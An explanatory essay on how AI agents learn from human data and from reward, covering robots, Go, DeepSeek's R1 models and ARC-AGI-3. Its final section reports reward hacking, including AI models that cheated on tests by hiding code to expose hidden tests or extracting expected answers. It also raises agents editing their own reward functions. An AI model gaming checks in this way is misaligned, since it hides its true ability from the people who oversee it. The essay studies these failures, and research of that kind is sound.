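Success on familiar tasks can hide a lack of generality. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports that π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at instructions such as putting a cup in a basket. The model failed all 20 attempts when the instruction described the object indirectly, for example as the thing that would fix a broken mug, and also failed all 20 when it had to choose the smallest object or the odd one out. The robot could evidently handle the objects but could not work out which one the person meant. The developers of a competing system ran these small tests, and their own system succeeded every time.

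Practising for reward may help agents handle some unfamiliar situations. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning makes such models considerably better at handling new instructions and physical conditions than demonstrations alone do, although the training requires far more resources. But rewarding a robot for finishing a task quickly will not teach it what glue is for if nothing in its practice requires that knowledge.

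Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, skipped both stages of robot training. They gave a general-purpose AI agent the controls of a robot and let it write programs, watch the results and revise its actions. With no training on the tasks or surroundings, it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations, which included precise movements and soft objects. Knowledge from a language model, which has learned from human text and then from rewards, can therefore sometimes replace task demonstrations, at least when the robot has time to stop and reason.

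### When human data helps and when it holds the agent back

Unlike the lock, Go rewards even random play, because one of the two players wins. AlphaGo Zero therefore received useful rewards from its first game. Its opponent improved as it did, so wins remained neither too rare nor too common. In Minecraft, a random player can play for years without finding a diamond, and no opponent makes the task easier at the start. Human data is most valuable in games like Minecraft, because it helps the agent reach the first reward.

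Go also has a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero could try a move, see exactly what position followed and take the move back, all with very little computation. It played 4.9 million games in three days. A robot making espresso that many times, at 200 seconds per attempt, would need 31 years of continuous work, and sixteen robots would still need about two years. A world model may shorten this, as it did for Dreamer 3, but errors in the model can mislead the agent, a problem AlphaGo Zero did not face because it had the exact rules of Go.

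The reward in Go captures the goal exactly and completely, because only winning matters, so a strange move that wins is a good move. In a household, a strange way of cleaning may be fast and still upset the people who live there. Staying close to human behaviour in that setting not only helps the agent explore but also preserves preferences that nobody wrote into the reward.

Staying close to human demonstrations limits the agent when people are poor at the task, or slow at it because of the controls they have to use. A designer can reduce this problem by weakening the penalty for departing from the human policy as the agent improves, or by letting a search override that policy, as in AlphaGo. Both methods need a reward reliable enough to show when the agent has found something better.

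The results from StarCraft and Dreamer 3 are hard to fit to a simple rule about when agents need human data. Human data made a great difference in StarCraft, even though the game offers self-play, a simulator and an exact reward, while Dreamer 3 found diamonds in an open world without demonstrations. In both cases, the need for human data depended on how long a chain of actions the agent had to get right before it could learn anything from reward. The rules of the game, the agent's controls and the way it learns all affect this.

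Tests on unfamiliar games and instructions matter most for general intelligence, but it is hard to measure how much each training stage contributes to the results. SIMA 2 differed from SIMA 1 in its pretrained model, its recordings of human play and its use of reward, all at once. A clearer test would start several agents from the same pretrained model, train some with demonstrations, some with reward and some with both, and compare them on games that none had played.

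## Language models: pretraining on human text followed by designed rewards

Language models are trained in the same two stages as AlphaStar, imitation and then reward, but their imitation stage is far larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its base model V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### Pretraining as imitation

Predicting the next token is behavioural cloning in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the writer's action. Small errors can add up here too, because each token the model writes becomes part of the situation for the next one. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton describes what a model learns from such data as "here's a situation, and here's what a person did".

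Pretraining on text differs from imitation learning in robotics in whose behavior is imitated. A recording for a kitchen robot shows one person doing one job, which the robot will later do in that person's place. A web page may contain a student's question, a wrong answer from one stranger and a correction from another, and the model learns to continue all of them. If the text so far looks like a careless forum post, a careless answer is the best prediction, even if the model gives good answers after a better opening. A base model's performance therefore depends heavily on how a request is worded, and later training can improve it a lot just by making the model give good answers routinely.

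The text also does not come with a goal for the model to pursue. The writers had purposes, but a page seldom shows whether they achieved them. Most published text is also a finished product. DeepSeek-AI (2025) points out in *DeepSeek-R1* that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking steps. A textbook proof omits failed attempts, so the model sees few examples of someone noticing a mistake and recovering from it. DAgger was designed to collect that kind of example.

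Text offers more than recorded actions in one respect, because predicting it can require predicting something other than human behavior. In a tide table, for example, the next number depends on the sea rather than on the person who typed it. This is an exception to Sutton's claim that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. His claim is stronger for the results of the model's own actions, because the model takes no actions that affect anything during pretraining.

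### Learning from checked answers

The reward stage uses verifiable rewards, for example on maths problems with a known numerical answer or programming exercises with tests. The model writes several answers to each question, usually after long written reasoning. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, and the slightly changed model answers the next questions.

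DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sets the size of each change by comparing answers to the same question. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

with both statistics taken over the group. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The group's average takes the place of a value function, which saves training a second network.

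The training step then changes the log-probability of every token in an answer in proportion to the answer's advantage. Clipping limits how far a single update can move any token's probability. A KL penalty, like the one used for AlphaStar, discourages the model from drifting from an earlier version of itself.

Because the program checks only the final answer, training reinforces a useless detour in a right answer as much as the step that solved the problem. Comparing answers within the group corrects some of this. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show that, leaving aside clipping and the penalty, how strongly training reinforces a feature depends on how much more often it appears in right answers than in wrong ones. If three of the four right answers (75%) and three of the 12 wrong ones (25%) check the result by substitution,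 checking becomes more common. A detour that appears in half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones is, on balance, neither reinforced nor discouraged.

### Reward with and without worked examples

DeepSeek trained two models from V3-Base. It trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning, without first training it on worked examples. The reward combined the usual checks for a correct answer and the right format. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all.

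On AIME 2024, a difficult American competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also became much longer, although the reward did not favor length. The model increasingly rechecked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use "wait" far more often.

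R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base to copy a few thousand worked examples written in a readable, conversational style. Next came training with rewards on reasoning tasks, another round of copying that included ordinary writing, and a final round of training with rewards. The table gives scores at several stages of training, all as percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating for competitive programmers.

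| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | R1 after reward on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

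The examples made the model more useful but did little to improve its mathematics. The final R1 was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions, but it scored about the same on AIME and lower on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. DeepSeek suspects that copying people can keep a model from finding better ways to reason. The comparison does not isolate that effect, because R1 also had extra data and extra rounds of training.

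R1-Zero also drew on human examples, because V3-Base had already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. This earlier training helps explain why R1-Zero could do without a separate imitation stage. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes the usual rule, which is to train a model by imitation until it sometimes succeeds, then only on its own attempts, because they suit its strengths. V3-Base already solved 15.6% of AIME problems, which was often enough to start training on reward.

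### Does reward add ability or select it?

If the base model could already solve some of these problems, reward may only have made it do so more often. Researchers test this by letting the base model try many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.02), its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (k = 256) is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. A user would still have to find the right answer among the wrong ones, so pass@k measures what the model can solve given k attempts rather than how useful the model is.

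*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reward-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained versions were better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version.

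An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in one training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

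With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some right answers by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest solvable problems in a set of school-level maths questions. The base model reached the right answer on 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. The base model also gave high probability to the solutions that its reward-trained version wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward had made existing reasoning more frequent without adding new reasoning.

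Copying a stronger model can give a learner solutions that it would never have found by itself, provided that some other system has found them. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reward-only training of a trillion-parameter model, reports that a smaller model that copied the large one's solutions did as well as, or better than, the same smaller model after prolonged reward training of its own.

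### Evidence that reward can build new procedures

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute what a falling pass@256 means in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. In a typical set-up, the model tries each problem eight times. If it succeeds at least once, its chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 1. More training on that problem cannot improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often and makes others rarer. Most ordinary training therefore goes to problems on which pass@256 can only fall.

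Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary reward training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, which hid the gain. Luck will account for some of the apparent gains, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average still fails all 256 attempts about three-quarters of the time. Luck is a harder explanation to defend for a second experiment, in which they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. These updates only made wrong answers less likely, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult sets of problems.

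Chen and colleagues also found that much of the decline in pass@256 came late in training. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on the two sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Part of what Yue and colleagues measured may therefore result from training too long on the wrong problems. Chen and colleagues used models of about 7 billion parameters and a single set of training problems, and larger systems might behave differently.

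Nobody can be sure what was in an ordinary language model's pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The network then earned a reward of 1 if it reduced a long string to a single target letter. It could write only 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one at a time on the harder problems.

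Before reward training, the network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into single steps, which pretraining had not contained. For instance, given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", it would turn "bae" into "a" in one step. Early in reward training, the network got better at applying single rules, and combined steps overtook single-rule steps only later.

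The same study compares GRPO, which learns from reward, with rejection fine-tuning, in which the network repeatedly trains to copy its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and copying the attempt reproduces that step. GRPO also learned from failed attempts, where invalid steps were more common, so it suppressed those steps.

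Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, to simplify logic circuits. They first showed it how to remove one gate at a time. Even with 1,024 attempts, it rarely solved problems that were too long for this method. After reward training, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Nine circuits called for a shortcut that its training had never required, and it used the shortcut correctly in seven of them.

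These results are consistent with the example of the 20-position lock. If a model picked the right symbol half the time at each position, it would open the lock about once in a million tries. Its pass@1,024 would be only 0.1%, and a researcher might conclude that it lacks the ability. But it would open a similar lock with four positions 6% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on short locks raised its accuracy to 95% per position, it would open the long one 36% of the time. Reward would have reinforced only individual choices that the model already made, but the model would now be able to do something it could not do before. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly trained on a mixture of problems, 60% of which were short enough to solve one rule at a time.

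What the base model has learned limits this process. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining so that the network saw about as many reducing steps but fewer of them in succession, reward training was much worse at producing combined rules. *Ring-Zero* states more broadly that reward training cannot invent a mathematical concept or proof technique that is absent from the pretraining data. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because a new technique may be a combination of old ones, and nobody has established how far such combinations can go.

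Many practical runs of reward training are too short to add much ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short training mainly taught the model to present its answers in a helpful form, while longer training modestly improved its reasoning. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, likewise argues that prolonged training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails however many attempts it gets.

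Combining reward with guidance from a teacher may further extend what a model can solve. The method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first finds problems that the model can barely solve, or can't solve, even in many attempts. A teacher gives guidance on those problems, and reward training then makes the new solutions reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. The result supports combining guidance with reward, but the new ability may have come from the teacher's guidance.

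### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that a reward can raise a test score even if it contains no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse.

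One explanation is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether contamination explains the effect, because the paper's training data does not appear among Qwen's listed sources. This is weak evidence, since overlap with the test matters most.

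Another explanation is that clipping makes the model drift towards what it already tends to do, even when rewards are decided by coin toss. Suppose clipping cancels any update that would take a token's probability more than a fifth above or below its starting value. A token at 0.1 can then move between 0.08 and 0.12. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping cancels some downward updates and no upward ones. Qwen already tends to write out its reasoning in the style of computer code, which may happen to help with maths. Critics reply that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

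Part of the gain may also come from better formatting of answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the base model's initial score was too low because the test format did not match the model's usual format. When Chen and colleagues accepted a right answer in any marked box, rather than only in the expected place, the base model's scores rose on every test they used.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already nearly do. In one experiment, the inputs were strings of random tokens and a coin toss decided every reward. Any improvement in the model's accuracy depended strongly on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction brought out useful behaviour, and some of the random updates strengthened it.

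*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. A higher score after reward training does not prove that the model learned anything from the reward. A convincing experiment also needs a run with random rewards, a test written after the model's pretraining, and more than one family of models.

### Transfer to work that no program can check

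General intelligence requires more than mathematics and code, so it matters whether skills learned from verifiable rewards carry over to other work. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared training on rewards with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies worked examples. In one task, a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model had to follow directions through city streets, which used compass points in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

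In the text version of the street task, the starting model took the right step 80.8% of the time under the new rule. Reward training raised this to 91.8%, while copying lowered it to 1.3%. In the card game, reward training raised the success rate only from 11.5% to 15.0%, and copying lowered it to 3.4%. The models trained by copying had learned the old rule too rigidly. But Chu and colleagues had to start with some copying, because otherwise the model did not produce answers in a form that a program could check. Both tests changed the training task only slightly, so the experiment does not show that reward training on a card game improves unrelated skills such as giving medical advice.

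DeepSeek's results cover a wider range of skills. The second and third columns of the table above show R1's scores before and after it trained on mathematics, code and logic. Its score rose from 66.1% to 70.7% on science questions and from 17.8% to 28.2% on short factual questions, though the second gain recovered only most of what the model had lost by copying the first examples. Its scores hardly changed on following instructions and fell slightly on general requests. Training on checkable problems helped with other problems that have a right answer but did little for open-ended ones.

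For open-ended work, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, with V3 judging which response in each pair was better. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit the reward model's faults. The score on ArenaHard, a test of general requests, still rose from 75.6% to 92.3% in that round. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, since DeepSeek had prompted V3 in ArenaHard's format to judge the pairs.

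Rubrics are an attempt to make such rewards more specific. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues gave each question a list of criteria with weights, and a language model judged whether a response met each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a question describes chest pain. The rubric gives 5 for advising emergency care, 2 for asking about medicines and 1 for plain language. A response that meets the first and last criteria earns 6/8 = 0.75. Gunjal and colleagues reported better results in medicine and science than with a single overall score from the judge.

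A rubric is partly a designed reward, since people can write and correct the criteria, and partly a learned one, since a model decides whether a response meets them. Rubrics therefore make good work easier to specify, but some difficulty remains. A rubric for a good short story would be much harder to write than one for a response about chest pain.

### How much an attempt can teach

Reward training also gets very little information from each attempt. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel observes that a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive a single result. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

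H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. At a success rate of 1% it is only about 0.08 bits, because failure was nearly certain anyway. At 99% it is again 0.08. Training on problems of middling difficulty therefore makes better use of each attempt, and *Ring-Zero* reports that too many easy problems slow learning down.

Text provides a training signal at every token. A token to which the model assigned a probability of one quarter carries 2 bits of information. At this rate, a text of 10,000 tokens carries 20,000 bits, about 250,000 times as much as the outcome of one attempt at a problem with a 1% success rate.

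Some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in a text record which of two synonyms the writer preferred or what a minor character is called. A pass-or-fail result indicates whether the model's own method worked, and the designers want to improve that method. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers gave at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, which is less than a megabyte, while pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens would give nearly two terabytes even at 1 bit per token. The reward stage still raised AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9%. So little information was enough because pretraining had already supplied the mathematics, and the reward mainly had to indicate which ways of using it worked.

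A system can learn a lot from rewards that carry few bits. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games gave at most 4.9 million bits about who won, but its search turned those results into a detailed training target for every move. That search used an exact simulator of the game, and where none exists, an agent would have to learn from what it observes. Patel argues that animals do this, learning far more from watching their surroundings than from reward alone. The obvious equivalent for a language model is to train it on everything it observes while working, but he has heard from researchers that the simplest version of this does not work well.

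### Games that must be learned by playing

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark introduced in 2026, tests whether these models can learn something new by acting. It consists of small games that the player has to work out by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that people can solve all of the games. In the paper's April revision, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

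The scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026, *Claude Opus 5*), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation measured GPT-6 Astra's score with its standard harness, the same software it uses to connect every company's model to the games.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The games and the model were the same in both tests, so the model seems to have done worse in the standard harness in large part because it lacked a good way to keep track of what it had found out. At least for small games, this makes it more plausible that, as the critics replied to Byrnes, a model with fixed weights can learn a good deal if it handles its notes well.

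The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is strong evidence against the view that systems trained first on human text cannot cope with unfamiliar interactive tasks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reward training, because the scores do not separate that effect from those of pretraining and practice on similar games. The games are also short and self-contained, so they do not test the kind of learning that a new job can require, which may take months and depend on remembering what was learned in the first weeks.

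### Sutton's objection and Patel's reply

In the 2025 interview, Sutton argued that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that language models have none. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton replied that it does not change the world, because a system that only predicts tokens has no influence on which ones arrive. Without a goal, he argued, no output is right or wrong. He concluded that pretraining cannot supply useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an early guess about the truth, and nothing counts as the truth in such a system.

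This is a fair description of a base model but not of R1-Zero, which had a clear standard of success during its reward stage. Patel raised this point with the example of models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but argued that mathematics is a special case because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, as in planning, whereas the physical world "has to be learned". Robots that first copy people and then practise for reward, such as the espresso makers, are a partial answer to his argument, though within a narrow range of jobs.

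In his later essay, Patel argues that imitation learning and reinforcement learning are continuous. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses a token and earns more reward the more probability it gave the right one. This is partly right mathematically, since both methods raise the log-probability of chosen tokens. But pretraining supplies the right token whatever the model guessed, and the guess does not affect what comes next. When an agent learns by reward, its choices affect what it faces next, which is the part of learning Sutton cares about.

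Patel's more important claim is that even if pretraining teaches a model only what people would say, it lets the model get some answers right, and the model can then learn from real results. He compares human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which people needed before they could build solar panels. He argues that AlphaZero's success without human games shows that AlphaGo didn't need them, but not that starting from them prevented further progress.

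Sutton agrees that engineers could in principle start with human knowledge, but he says that in practice this has always turned out badly, because people become attached to the approach that uses their knowledge and neglect methods that improve with more computation. In his later interview for Sequoia Capital, he says that language models made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation but will eventually suffer from the limits of what people have written down. His co-founder Khurram Javed tests whether a system really learns by itself by asking if it would go on improving while all the engineers were on holiday. Current reward training would fail this test, since people choose the problems and write the checks that determine the reward.

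Patel and Sutton also disagree about how children learn. Patel thinks that they begin by imitating and that people could never have worked out skills such as seal hunting without copying their elders. Sutton says that infants wave their arms and move their eyes with no example to follow. He accepts that culture depends on imitation but calls it a small addition to trial and error, and thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Even if he is right, R1-Zero can do mathematics and a squirrel cannot, so machines may not acquire abilities in the same order as animals did.

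Patel largely accepts Sutton's other main objection, that the models do not learn from experience once they are in use. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies the weakest point as cumulative learning, in which each new skill makes the next one easier to acquire. Patel suggests letting a model start its own fine-tuning whenever a problem does not fit in its context, and rewarding it for teaching itself well, though he does not claim to know whether this would work. He also expects that if language models become generally intelligent first, the systems they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's design.

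## When the designed reward differs from what was meant

Training on a reward can go wrong even if the agent learns quickly and well. The agent may learn to exploit a flawed reward, which is called reward hacking. Even when the reward is correct, the agent may learn a different goal that happened to match it during training, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

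*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course, and a robot that placed itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. A kitchen robot rewarded for a low count of dirty dishes could similarly put the plates away unwashed. In each case the agent earns a high reward while failing at the task.

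CoinRun provides an example of goal misgeneralisation. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then moved it, and the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, since only the coin earned anything. But going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward in training, so training did not teach the agents to distinguish the two.

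Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, explains how an actor-critic agent that plans can choose actions that conflict with its reward function. The agent receives a reward only after it acts, so it judges plans by its learned value function. Training makes the value function agree with the reward in familiar situations, but they can differ in new ones, which an inventive planner often considers. His clearest example is that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward for taking the drug would be high, but they choose according to their learned values, which weigh against taking it.

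More training on the same reward makes the boat better at circling, but it can correct the CoinRun agent, which earns nothing when it misses the coin. Byrnes therefore expects continued learning to correct goal misgeneralisation in most cases, with two exceptions. An agent may do something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function, before it is corrected. It may also avoid the situations that would correct it, as people do when they never try the drug.

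Both failures limit general learning as well as safety. Once the boat has learned to circle, further training teaches it nothing about racing, so the designers have to stop and fix the reward. For this reason, DeepSeek used its learned reward for only the last 400 steps of training. An agent with the wrong goal may do well until its situation changes, but general intelligence requires doing well after the change too.

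### When an imperfect reward is safe to maximise

Designers almost always use a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for what they really want. Skalse and colleagues asked when an agent could improve its proxy reward without any risk of doing worse by the true reward. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, moving from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other.

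Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the household. Suppose the designer rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. No set of rooms then has a higher proxy total but a lower true total than another, so the proxy is safe. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic has a proxy total of 1 and a true total of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms has a proxy total of 0 and a true total of 2, so the proxy is hackable.

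A reward that ignores differences in importance can be safe if the differences are small enough. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each room it cleans. This is safe if the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, cleaning it is worth more than cleaning the attic and bedroom together (2.5), but the robot would earn more for cleaning those two.

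Even the safe proxies in these examples become hackable if the robot can act at random. One such proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom. Plan A cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else, so its average proxy reward and average true reward are both 0.5. Plan B cleans the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day, so its average proxy reward is 0.4 and its average true reward is 1.4. A robot that switched from plan B to plan A would get more proxy reward but leave the house much dirtier.

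Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or gives them all the same return. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so for any other proxy, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The problem remains even if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor constant.

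The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but training may not take it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also counts cases that hardly matter. A dishwashing robot could in principle earn less reward by abandoning the dishes and solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to find that policy. Their results cover only finite environments and Markov rewards. They still pose a problem for designers who want to reward a narrow task and leave everything else alone, because a reward for washing dishes is always hackable relative to everything people care about.

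*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more practically. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. An agent trained on the proxy is reward hacking if it does worse by the true reward than the base policy did. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen. That is an improvement if a person used to clean only the attic, but reward hacking if the person used to clean all three rooms. Under this definition, an imperfect reward can be good enough, which the stricter definition almost rules out.

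### Sudden failures in more capable agents

In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues trained agents on flawed, hand-written proxy rewards in several simulated environments. Skalse and colleagues report that reward hacking occurred in five of the nine settings. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was the cars' average speed, but the real aim was short journeys. Agents with larger networks learned to stop a car on the slip road, which prevented others from joining the motorway and kept the cars already on it moving fast.

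In some of these failures, the proxy and true rewards rose together as the agents improved, until the true reward abruptly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who had tested only the weaker agents would have had good evidence that the reward worked. It is therefore risky to assume that a reward that has caused no trouble so far will keep working as agents improve.

Pan and colleagues compared more and less capable versions of the same kind of agent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute more recently compared different companies' language models and, unlike Pan and colleagues, found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The institute attributes much of the difference between models to how their developers trained them. The findings are compatible,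 since a more capable agent may find more loopholes while its training affects whether it uses them.

### Reward hacking by language-model agents

The current evidence comes mostly from tests in which trained agents receive no reward. Many still look for ways to raise their score without doing the task, probably because reward training strengthened this habit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a supporting test in which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, which was trained with reward from the same base model, used them 13.9% of the time. The paper treats this result as only suggestive because it covers one model family.

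Reward training may not be the original cause of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan (2026) turned classic safety tests for reinforcement learning into text. Language models with no training on these tasks already earned high visible reward while doing badly on a hidden measure of safety. Training on the visible reward then widened the gap. The models could find a strategy that earned reward from the start, and they settled on it before discovering safer ones.

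METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

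The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because few long tasks were left. METR does not consider any of these figures reliable. A developer who used such a score as a reward would face the same uncertainty, because the score could rise through better programming or better cheating.

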